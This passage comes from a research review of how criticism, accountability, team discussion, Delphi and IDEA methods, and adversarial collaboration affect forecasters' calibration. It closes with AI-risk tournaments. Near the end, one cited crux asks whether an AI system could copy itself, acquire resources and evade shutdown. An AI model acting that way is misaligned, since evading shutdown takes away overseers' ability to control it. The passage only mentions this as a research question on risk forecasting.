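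Sieck and colleagues think people pick the option that feels more familiar, search their memory for an explanation of why it is true, and never try to explain the other one. An explanation usually seems more complete to its author than it is, so people end up too confident. In two experiments, they asked people to judge each option separately, as if in a true-or-false test, and overconfidence fell. On this account, a forecaster has to build a case for the other outcome, because adding a brief objection to a finished explanation will not do much.

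Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston got a similar result in 1984 with the death-penalty studies, which supporters and opponents had each interpreted as supporting their own side. Telling readers to be fair and unbiased made no difference, but telling them to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if its results had pointed the other way removed most of the bias. The experiment measured attitudes to evidence rather than probabilities, but it suggests that a specific instruction works better than a general appeal to be careful.

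Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who explain why an event might happen then judge it more likely, even though they have learned nothing new. Considering the opposite may work simply because this bias offsets overconfidence. If so, it would make a forecast worse when the original was about right or too cautious. Asking for too many objections can also backfire. In a 2002 study of hindsight by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker, people who had to list ten ways events could have turned out differently found this so difficult that the actual outcome seemed more inevitable. By comparison, nobody in Koriat's Experiment 1 listed more than four reasons of any one kind.

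*Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) compared considering the alternative with listing missing facts that would help you decide. The critic in the OpenAI example did something like the second by asking how often companies at that stage move so fast. In an experiment with 254 participants and four-option questions, people with no extra task were overconfident by 23.5 points, those who gave reasons for a rejected option by 17.2, and those who listed missing facts by 15.5. People who considered an alternative were just as confident as those with no extra task but got more answers right (44.2% against 37.6%), presumably because some of them switched answers. People who listed missing facts became less confident, and their share of right answers did not change significantly.

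A further experiment tested whether people who list unknowns simply lower their confidence on every question. Its questions were drawn at random from a pool of more than 778,000. Random selection matters because some psychologists attribute overconfidence in trivia experiments partly to researchers choosing tricky questions. Overconfidence was indeed modest, and listing unknowns cut it from 5.5 points to 0.8, whereas considering the alternative had no significant effect (4.5 to 3.4). On topics where people were overconfident, such as the calories in foods, listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. On other topics it made almost no difference. We would expect this pattern if people were noticing real gaps in their knowledge rather than lowering their confidence because the task suggested they should, although the difference between the two kinds of topic was not quite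 statistically significant. People also always answered the questions without a task first, and no control group answered both halves without one.

### From trivia to forecasts

In 1982, Fischhoff and Don MacGregor tested whether confidence works the same way for future events as for trivia questions, whose answers already exist and may be half remembered. According to Perceptronics, they ran three experiments in which people predicted results such as those of elections and sports matches in the coming month. They found almost no difference in calibration between these predictions and answers to equally difficult trivia questions, so overconfidence carries over to forecasts. Writing reasons may not reduce it there, however, since Sieck and colleagues list this same paper among the failures to replicate the effect of writing reasons.

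The remedy also failed in its largest test on real forecasts. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked American lawyers with a case due for trial to state the minimum result they would count as a win and the probability that they would achieve it. Some of the lawyers first had to give reasons why they might fail. The researchers later learned the outcomes of 481 cases. The lawyers had given themselves a 64.3% chance on average, whether or not they had listed reasons, and reached their goals about 57% of the time. In both groups, lawyers who gave themselves a chance above 60% were overconfident. Those who had listed reasons were better calibrated only among the least confident lawyers, and this comparison involved just 65 people.

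The failure is informative because the lawyers had a lot of relevant knowledge and most of them produced objections, such as weak evidence, unpredictable juries and unattractive clients. Only about 3% listed the skill, experience or preparation of the lawyers involved first, and 18 of those required to give reasons refused. One possible explanation is that trial lawyers think about the weaknesses of their cases all the time, so they learn no more from writing one down than Koriat's participants learned from writing a supporting reason. Lawyers also have professional reasons to be confident and, unlike most forecasters, can influence the outcome.

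Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, broke the forecast into parts instead of asking for objections. In April 2019, 96 people in Spain gave the probability that the British prime minister Theresa May would call an election within 30 days, and answered similar questions about Coca-Cola's chief executive and the tennis player Rafael Nadal. They then estimated what chance of winning May would need before she called an election, and what her chance of winning actually was, before answering the original question again.

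Nearly 64% of the participants gave at least one forecast that did not fit their other estimates. For instance, someone might think May's chance of winning an election was higher than she required to call one, but still consider an election unlikely. Even after seeing the component estimates, 69% kept their original forecast. Those who revised improved their Brier scores by about 0.05 on average.

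That gain is weak evidence that the exercise improves forecasts. No comparison group answered the question twice without the steps in between, and people who choose to revise may be those with the most to correct. The exercise also covered only three events, none of which seems to have happened, so anyone who lowered a forecast for any reason would have scored better. Gomez and colleagues combined people's two intermediate estimates with a formula, and the results were more accurate than the first answers. Part of this improvement came from moving less knowledgeable people's forecasts towards 50%. About half of the combined forecasts still scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The exercise exposed inconsistent assumptions quite well, but most participants didn't correct them.

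### Having to justify oneself to others

In all these experiments people wrote reasons without having to defend them to anyone. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to others "accountability". Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on it in 1999 and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People are most likely to examine their own reasoning if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know and who cares about accuracy. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is interested in how people reached their judgment rather than in a particular conclusion.

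These conditions prevent people from satisfying an audience in easier ways, by agreeing with its known views or defending a position they have already taken. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, participants who knew the audience's politics shifted their stated views towards the audience's, and those who had already stated a view produced more arguments for that view. Participants who faced an audience whose views they didn't know, before committing themselves, thought about the issues in more complex ways and anticipated objections.

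When people learn that they must give reasons also affects their confidence. In 1987 Tetlock and Jae Il Kim had people predict how someone would answer items on a personality questionnaire. Participants who learned before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate and less overconfident. Those who learned afterwards did not benefit in the same way. If the comparison with people holds at all, a critic should help an AI system less when it is introduced after the system has stated a probability.

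The effect of accountability also depends on what the audience evaluates. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared process accountability with outcome accountability in 1996. People who expected to explain how they had reached their probability judgments were better calibrated than people who were not accountable to anyone. Those who expected to be evaluated only on accuracy showed no such gain, and their judgments became noisier. Being evaluated on accuracy gives people no guidance on how to improve it, and may lead them to try one approach after another.

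Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga found a limit to this advantage in 2011. Their participants learned to predict a number from several cues. People under process accountability did better than people under outcome accountability when each cue added to or subtracted from the result, but not when the effect of one cue depended on another. De Langhe and colleagues explain that having to justify a process encourages people to work out a rule for each cue, and such rules fail when the cues interact. Cues interact in many forecasts. For example, a large majority in parliament makes a bill likely to pass only if there is time for a vote. People who have to justify themselves also tend to use more of the available information, including irrelevant details. Tetlock and Boettger showed in 1989 that this can make their predictions worse.

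Political and economic forecasting is harder still, because chance plays a large part and forecasters often want one side to win. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral thesis that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made it worse, although certain kinds helped in some settings. The most relevant evidence on this comes from a year-long experiment within a forecasting tournament.

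### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A group can also appoint a devil's advocate to object to its members' views. Charles Schwenk combined the laboratory studies of this method in a 1990 meta-analysis. Most compared people who received an expert's recommendation with people who also received a devil's advocate's critique of it. The critique led to better decisions. Schwenk also examined dialectical inquiry, a more elaborate method that sets the original plan against a complete counter-plan based on opposite assumptions. He found that it had no consistent benefit over the expert's advice alone. The studies measured the quality of decisions and predictions, but not whether probabilities were calibrated.

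Walters and colleagues suggest that a devil's advocate might have an advantage over a critic who only points out missing information, because a concrete alternative is easier to argue for and a critic often can't tell which gaps another person would recognise if prompted. They also think considering both the alternative and the unknowns may work better than either alone, but they did not test the combination.

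In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared appointed devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions to the problem they were discussing than groups with a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate also prompted people to think of more arguments for their original view, although the role is meant to do the opposite.

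A rational listener should also care whether dissent is sincere. If a colleague who normally agrees with a forecaster disagrees, the disagreement is itself evidence, because the colleague may have seen something the forecaster missed. A devil's advocate would object to any forecast, so only the content of the objection can be informative. A forecaster who looks for flaws in that content can usually find some, and may then feel that the forecast has passed a test. Nemeth and colleagues counted thoughts and solutions rather than scoring probabilities, so their results don't show whether sincere dissent improves calibration.

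## Forecasting tournaments and teams

Most laboratory studies of accountability lasted a single session, and the experimenters usually knew the right answers. Between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers tested the same ideas on real forecasts. They did this in a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. Their group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and had them work under different conditions. After two years its forecasts were so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups.

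### Grading the explanation or the forecast

The project's fourth year produced the closest human test of whether forecasters do better when they have to justify themselves. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,850 forecasters over ten months and 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory or North Korea would test a long-range missile. Some worked alone and others in teams. Everyone took a 90-minute online course that taught them, among other things, to check how often similar events had happened before. Everyone could also write a rationale for each forecast and revise the forecast at any time. The researchers scored a random third of the forecasters on the quality of their process, another third on accuracy, and the rest on both equally.

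The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it measured diligence: how often people updated their forecasts, how many links their rationales contained, how many news stories they opened, and how many rationales they put forward for rating. In earlier years, people who did more of these things had been more accurate.

The other half came from readers. Forecasters marked the comments they thought most useful, and the researchers removed the author's name and probability from each. About eleven forecasters from another part of the tournament then rated each comment from 1 to 5 for how useful it was to their own forecasts and how well it applied what the course taught. The researchers corrected the ratings for harsh and lenient raters. Authors received a monthly score and examples of good rationales, but no objections to their rationales or forecasts. In the first three months, they received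 only the examples and the diligence score.

People scored on accuracy saw their Brier scores whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. People scored on process learned how events had turned out, but saw their Brier scores only after the season.

Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts in each condition daily and scored the averages. The scores below are Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, where a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The last column shows how often readers changed their forecasts after reading a rationale.

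| Forecasters scored on | Brier score of the averaged forecasts | Readings that led to a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Process and accuracy | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |

The process group's averaged forecasts were significantly worse than those of either other group. On questions from early in the season, individuals scored on process were about as accurate as those scored on accuracy, but on later questions they were less accurate. Individuals scored on both were about as accurate as the accuracy group throughout. Chang and colleagues think that guidelines protect beginners from common mistakes, but that people judged only on accuracy are freer to try different approaches and keep the ones that work.

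The tournament result seems to contradict the laboratory finding that process accountability is better for calibration. But the laboratory tasks were more stable and gave people little chance to learn from results. In the tournament, the accuracy group received prompt scores for ten months. The process group received slower feedback on something other than accuracy, so the groups differed in feedback as well as in accountability. More people also dropped out of the process group than the accuracy group, at least among those who worked alone (22% against 14%).

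It is also unclear whether the difference lies in calibration or resolution, because the researchers did not split the Brier score. An average of many people's forecasts tends to be too cautious, since each person has only part of the evidence. A group whose average is bolder can therefore score better without knowing more. Two results suggest that this happened. The accuracy group's scores varied more from question to question, as they would if its forecasts were bolder. Its growing lead was also clearest on a second measure, the distance between probability and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. On that measure, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects an error of 0.42 if they say so and only 0.30 if they say 100%. Statistically recalibrating both groups' averages might have closed part of the gap.

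Chang and colleagues also report a score of 0.41 for people who were not accountable for anything, against 0.28 for people scored on accuracy on the same separate website. This large difference is weak evidence that accountability helps, because the unaccountable forecasters also had no training and received no feedback. They had volunteered after press coverage of the tournament and faced fewer entry requirements than the main participants. The researchers give conflicting accounts of whether they divided these volunteers between the two groups at random. Training probably explains little of the difference, since an untrained group scored on accuracy did about as well as a trained one (0.27 and 0.28). But people who never see a score have little incentive to keep their forecasts up to date, whether or not anyone asks them to explain their reasoning. And because all the main groups could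 write rationales, the experiment doesn't show how writing them affects a forecaster.

### Persuasive rationales and accurate ones

Because the readers were forecasting the same events, the researchers could also measure how the rationales affected the readers' forecasts. A reader who revised a forecast could say which rationale had prompted the change. For example, one rationale gave military, economic and political reasons why nobody was likely to announce a no-fly zone over Syria by the deadline, and a reader lowered their forecast from 30% to 15%. Nobody announced one, so the researchers credited the rationale with both persuading the reader and improving their accuracy.

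Rationales by people scored on process led readers to revise their forecasts about 29% more often than rationales by people scored on accuracy. In every condition, about 85% of revisions went in the right direction, and the average improvement was about the same. Grading the explanations therefore made them more persuasive without making them misleading, but it did not make their writers better forecasters and may have made them worse.

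The 85% figure probably overstates how much the rationales helped. There was no comparison with people who revised without reading anything. On questions like the one about Syria, where something dramatic has to happen before a deadline, the event usually doesn't happen and becomes less likely each week. Most people who return to such a question will correctly lower their forecast.

Readers rated the process group's rationales as more useful, but those rationales were also longer and drew on more of the course's concepts. After the researchers adjusted for length and number of concepts, the group's advantage disappeared. Better forecasters tended to write comments that readers found more useful, but the correlation was only 0.27. Anyone who picked forecasters by the quality of their explanations would do better than chance but still make many mistakes.

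### What teams added

Unlike the raters, members of the project's teams could answer one another. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, when the project tested training, teamwork and the selection of top forecasters. In the first year, some people worked alone, some worked alone but saw the distribution of other people's forecasts, and others joined teams of up to 25 that talked through a website. The teams learned how to explain their forecasts and offer constructive critiques, so members were explicitly encouraged to criticise their peers' forecasts.

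The people who saw only numbers are a valuable comparison group because they had other forecasters' probabilities but not their reasons. The table gives first-year Brier scores, again on a scale from 0 to 2, for forecasts made in the first and last weeks of questions that stayed open for at least a month. "Trained" forecasters had taken a 45-minute course on probability.

| | Untrained, first week | Untrained, last week | Trained, first week | Trained, last week |
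|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| In a team | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

In the first week, teams were hardly better than people who saw only the numbers, but by the last week they were clearly better. This growing advantage fits better with teammates passing on news than with teammates finding flaws in one another's reasoning. If finding flaws were the main benefit, we would expect to see it from the start. But among people who had taken a different course, on building scenarios, teams were already ahead by 0.03 in the first week and were ahead by 0.04 in the last. Mellers and colleagues found that the teams' advantage remained after they accounted for when people forecast and how often they updated.

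Teams had better resolution than people working alone in both years, but the researchers report a calibration benefit from teamwork only in the second. Training improved both calibration and resolution in both years. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, give clearer evidence from three years of data, covering nearly 500,000 forecasts on 344 questions. They compared the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome happened.

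| | Mean confidence | Right | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training made people less confident and slightly more accurate. The hour-long course included an explicit warning against overconfidence and a practice test with feedback. Teamwork made people a little more confident and considerably more accurate, so it reduced their overconfidence by increasing what they knew. Without training, the difference in overconfidence between teams and individuals was not statistically significant. Someone who wanted only better calibration could therefore have got most of it from a short course without critics. The remaining miscalibration was concentrated at the extreme, where forecasts of 100% came true 84% of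 the time, less often than forecasts of 95%, which came true 90% of the time. Neither teamwork nor training removed that drop.

### Selection, and the elite teams

After the first year, the project put its 60 best forecasters into five teams of twelve and called them superforecasters. In the second year, their Brier score was 0.25 in the first week of a question and 0.07 in the last, compared with 0.40 and 0.16 for ordinary trained teams. The superforecasters were better calibrated, but Mellers and colleagues attribute their accuracy largely to resolution. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

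Members of the elite teams were already good forecasters, so their scores alone don't show what the teams contributed. Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, compared forecasters who had narrowly earned an invitation to these teams with others who had narrowly missed one. The two groups had been almost equally accurate in the first year, so a sudden difference at the cutoff in the second year should come from the invitation. The invitation improved accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Besides discussion, however, it brought an honorary title, further training and unusually committed colleagues.

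Members of elite teams shared the discussion more evenly. In ordinary teams, on about half the questions, the most active member posted at least eight times as many comments as the average member. In elite teams the ratio was typically between three and six. Elite members also wrote longer first explanations and kept commenting afterwards. Across all teams, accuracy was higher when a larger share of members commented, up to about 40%. Horowitz and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the comments by the words they contained. In elite teams, forecasts were more accurate when the accompanying comment both referred to teammates' work and added the writer's own analysis, such as a rough calculation they asked others to criticise.

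These patterns are correlations and may not be causal. In the 2017 experiment, the diligence score gave people points for habits that had distinguished accurate forecasters in earlier years, such as updating often and including many links in their rationales. These people were less accurate than those who earned points for being right. Good forecasters may comment a lot because they are interested and well informed, in which case asking others to comment more would not make them good forecasters.

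### When discussion helps

In the tournament, teams improved forecasts over weeks or months, but short conversations improve them less reliably. In *Wise teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) studied 969 face-to-face discussions by 211 teams in the laboratory. People estimated quantities such as distances, dates and stock prices, talked for a few minutes, and then gave new estimates privately, without having to agree. The researchers compared each team's average estimate before and after the discussion, so a discussion counted as helpful only if it beat simple averaging. This is the right control, and few of the other studies have it.

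Ike Silver and Mellers said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that groups became more confident after discussion about 90% of the time, but more accurate only about 55% to 60% of the time. Participants expected discussion to help and afterwards believed that it had. If forecasting teams behave the same way, a forecaster's feeling that a forecast has survived criticism is poor evidence that the forecast has improved.

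Discussion helped most when the members who were closest to the truth at the start were also the most confident, because groups tend to follow their most confident member. Silver and colleagues call this match between accuracy and confidence collective confidence calibration. Unlike ordinary calibration, it depends only on members' relative confidence, so a group can have it even if everyone is overconfident, as long as the best-informed member is the most confident.

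Some kinds of criticism could therefore mislead a group. Suppose a critic makes every member less sure, and the careful, knowledgeable members take the objections most seriously. Average overconfidence falls, but the least knowledgeable members are now relatively more confident, and the group will follow them. Mellers told Knowledge at Wharton that she and Silver were considering advising group members to think of at least one reason they might be wrong, to hear everyone's estimate and reasons, and to change their own estimates only if they trust the reasons for doing so.

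Discussion may also teach people how much they know. *Group Discussions Improve Competence Calibration*, an experimental study in *Management Science*, found that people's ratings of their own competence normally match their accuracy poorly. After group discussions of unrelated problems, the match improved, and averages that gave more weight to people who rated themselves highly became more accurate. Because the discussions covered different problems, these gains cannot have come from learning facts about the test questions.

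### Delphi and IDEA

If groups follow confident people, one remedy is to hide who said what. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method for this purpose at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. It works as follows:

1. Each expert answers the question privately.
2. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, usually the median and the spread, sometimes with the reasons.
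3. Each expert revises privately, and the facilitator may repeat the cycle until the answers settle.
4. The median or mean of the last round is the group's answer.

In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright tallied Delphi's results in published experiments. It beat the average of the first-round answers in twelve comparisons, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, lost in one and tied in two. Most of these studies measured the error of numerical estimates, so they provide little evidence about calibrated probabilities.

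An earlier experiment by Rowe and Wright (1996) is more informative about criticism. After their first forecasts, some participants saw a statistical summary of the other answers, some saw the other participants' reasons, and some simply answered again. Accuracy improved in all three conditions, which shows that a second attempt can help by itself. People who read reasons changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes were more likely to be improvements, so the reasons seem to have helped them judge when to revise.

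The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Victoria Hemming and colleagues set out in a 2018 guide, adds conversation to Delphi. Each participant first researches the question alone and, for a probability, writes down the lowest and highest plausible values and then a best guess, with reasons. Asking for the two limits first makes people look for evidence on both sides before they settle on a number. The participants then see one another's estimates under code names and discuss them, while a facilitator encourages them to question the evidence and clear up different readings of the question. Everyone then makes a second, private estimate, and the facilitator averages these, usually with equal weights. Participants don't have to reach a consensus, which removes one incentive to give in to others.

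Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 future measurements and events on the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants in eight groups. Averaged judgments almost always beat individual ones, and judgments improved further after discussion. Some of that improvement came from clearing up ambiguous wording. A critic can help by correcting a forecaster's misreading of a question, but a better-written question would achieve the same. All participants went through both rounds, so there was no comparison group that revised without discussion.

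Hannah Fraser and colleagues used a version of IDEA to predict which findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. In a small validation test, reported in 2023, the groups classified 84% of the findings correctly. When a finding that held up was compared with one that did not, the groups had given the first a higher probability 94% of the time. These are excellent results for telling the two kinds of finding apart, but they are weak evidence about calibration. The 84% depends only on which side of 50% each probability fell. The 94% depends only on how the groups ranked the findings, so it would have been the same if they had halved every probability.

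Because IDEA collects written reasons, researchers can also test whether better reasoning goes with better forecasts. Anca Hanea and colleagues (2021) weighted participants' forecasts using measures such as the reasons they gave, how engaged they were and how willing they were to change their minds. Most of the weighted averages did better than a simple average or median, but they differed very little from one another in accuracy or calibration, even though some used much cruder measures, such as how extreme a person's estimates were.

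Small groups that discuss a question can also answer it more accurately than large crowds of people answering alone. At a live event, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five that had to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. In 2022, Guillaume Dezecache and colleagues found that small groups that discussed future events also predicted them better than individuals or crowds did. On a question like the Eiffel Tower's height, though, a group can become much more accurate just by ignoring one member's wild guess, which requires hardly any argument.

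Members of tournament teams had some of the same protection as participants in Delphi and IDEA. Mellers told Pharmacy Times that they could discuss their reasons but still submit anonymous forecasts, an arrangement that "protects dissent" (*Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*). Teams in meetings usually have to agree on one answer, so the tournament results may not apply to them.

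### How much of the gain comes from criticism

A team member's forecast may improve because a colleague raised a good objection. It may also improve because the member read a news story that a colleague posted, moved towards the team's average, or worked harder because colleagues were watching. The comparison with people who saw only numbers accounts for the pull of the average but doesn't rule out the other explanations. Horowitz and colleagues say they can't separate new information from better analysis with their design, and they doubt that the two are distinct in this setting. In the OpenAI example, the critic challenges the forecaster's reasoning by asking a question, but looking up the answer also gives the forecaster a new fact.

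A statistical analysis by Ville Satopää and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, divides the gains differently. They attribute errors to bias (probabilities that are too high or too low overall), too little information, and noise, which is variation in the forecasts unrelated to the events. According to a summary on the blog Entropic Thoughts, about three fifths of the improvement from teamwork came from less noise, and the rest was split between more information and less bias. The improvement from training came almost entirely from less noise.

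Averaging also reduces noise, and it takes much less effort than discussion. If a person's forecast depends partly on mood or on the last article they read, the mean of several forecasts will be steadier. A colleague who objects to an odd number may have much the same effect. Less noise also improves calibration, because noisy forecasts stray towards 0% and 100% without good reason. The part of the gain that comes from shared information is harder to replace, but in a team of volunteers it depends on members reading different things.

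To isolate the effect of criticism, an experiment would have to give every forecaster the same documents and the same summary of other people's probabilities, let everyone revise, and show objections to only half the forecasters. The 1996 Delphi experiment comes closest, but it used numerical forecasts and let people read one another's reasons without asking anyone to object. Such control is practically impossible with thousands of volunteers who read the news every day, but much easier with language models, because the experimenter can decide exactly which documents each model receives.

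## Adversarial collaborations between forecasters who disagree

An adversarial collaboration begins with a disagreement, whereas tournament teammates cooperated and mostly had no opposing positions to defend. The opponents show that they can state each other's views fairly, then agree in advance on the evidence that would move each of them towards the other. A neutral moderator often enforces the rules. This process might expose hidden assumptions, because the critic sincerely disagrees and both sides have already agreed on what would change their minds.

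The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration" around 2000 and tried the method with his colleague Ralph Hertwig. They disagreed about why people who read a description of a woman often judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which can't be true. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Adversarial collaboration*, Kahneman thought people were judging how well the description fitted her, while Hertwig thought they were reading "and" as "or". The two ran experiments together instead of attacking each other's papers.

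Kahneman did not expect adversarial collaborations to change anyone's mind. The motto of his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* is "People don't change their minds." In *Keep your enemies close* (2022), Cory Clark, Philip Tetlock and colleagues defended the method on the grounds that an opponent who helps design the test will not let researchers protect a favourite theory by choosing definitions that suit it. An adversarial collaboration can therefore be useful to its audience even if neither side changes its mind.

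### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute applied a similar idea to forecasts in 2022. From June to October, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters answered questions about threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They forecast first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another mixed team's work.

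The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the forecaster, so on long-run questions it rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued for such measures in *Improving judgments of existential risk*. These rewards give people a reason to understand the other side, but they have the same weakness as Hubinger's market maker, because they depend on opinions about the event rather than the event itself.

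The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is less risky when no result will prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

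The contrast between the short and long run is weak evidence for this, because anyone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away should also make unremarkable forecasts for the next few years. The overestimates are stronger evidence, since participants had an incentive to predict one another correctly.

Some people blamed the participants' preparation instead. McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He had also forgotten that smart people might see recent AI progress as mostly hype, and he was not ready to argue with them.

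### Which side was more accurate

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table gives results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Percentages are the probabilities each group gave to the outcome that occurred, and the other figures are median estimates. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of language models.

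| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | Higher than expected |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | Higher than expected |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | Higher than expected |
| AI reaches gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
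| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts were more accurate on AI, and the superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The split seems to reflect how much change each group expected more than a difference in skill. The superforecasters expected less change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen and less accurate on AI. The four AI results are also weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because they largely share one cause, the rapid improvement of language models.

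Individual participants were less accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts, which does not require them to persuade each other, improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so it did not help settle the long-run dispute.

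These scores compare groups, not forecasts before and after discussion, so they don't show whether participants who changed their forecasts became more accurate. One question suggests that they didn't always. The experts' forecasts of spending on the largest AI training runs were apparently too low initially and fell further during the tournament, while the superforecasters' rose a little. Participants who argued for low figures said that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. GPT-4 came out the following March, and OpenAI's chief executive later said that it had cost more than $100 million to train. One question can't show whether revisions generally improved accuracy, but an argument based on stable past costs would have been hard to rebut at the time.

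### Two months of argument about AI risk

Critics of the tournament suspected that the two sides had not engaged deeply enough, so the institute brought together a smaller group in April and May 2023, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Eleven "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, were expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) above 10%.

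The participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks they also met on calls in pairs, one from each side, to summarise each other's views and look for questions whose answers might change their minds. The institute's staff moderated about 35 hours of these calls. The sceptics also read material on AI risk, and most of them attended sessions with experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

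| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points. But the concerned group's median, which started at 250 times the sceptics', was still 167 times as high at the end. The sceptics' mean moved away from the concerned group.

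Even this small convergence had little to do with argument. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the attention AI had begun to receive from governments and the public after GPT-4's release. One cited a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans arrived, one moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not meet the definition of catastrophe, and one gave no reason. There was no comparison group that followed the news for two months without opponents, and such a group might have converged just as much.

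Each side could summarise the other's arguments fairly well, so ignorance of those arguments probably doesn't explain the remaining disagreement. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes shared priors and the two sides started from different ones. They also doubted each other's judgement.

### What the cruxes explained

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. They and the staff came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. For each, participants gave the probability of a yes by 2030 and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The probability of catastrophe after a no follows from these and the original forecast, because

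P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no)

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer was expected to change one person's view, and by how much it was expected to narrow the gap between two people's views. A question therefore scores low if it will almost certainly resolve as no, even if a yes would have a huge effect.

The crux that would narrow the gap most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The table shows how the answer would affect two participants, identified by aliases the researchers gave them. They are the middle pair when all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant are ranked by how much this question would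 narrow their gap.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, original forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

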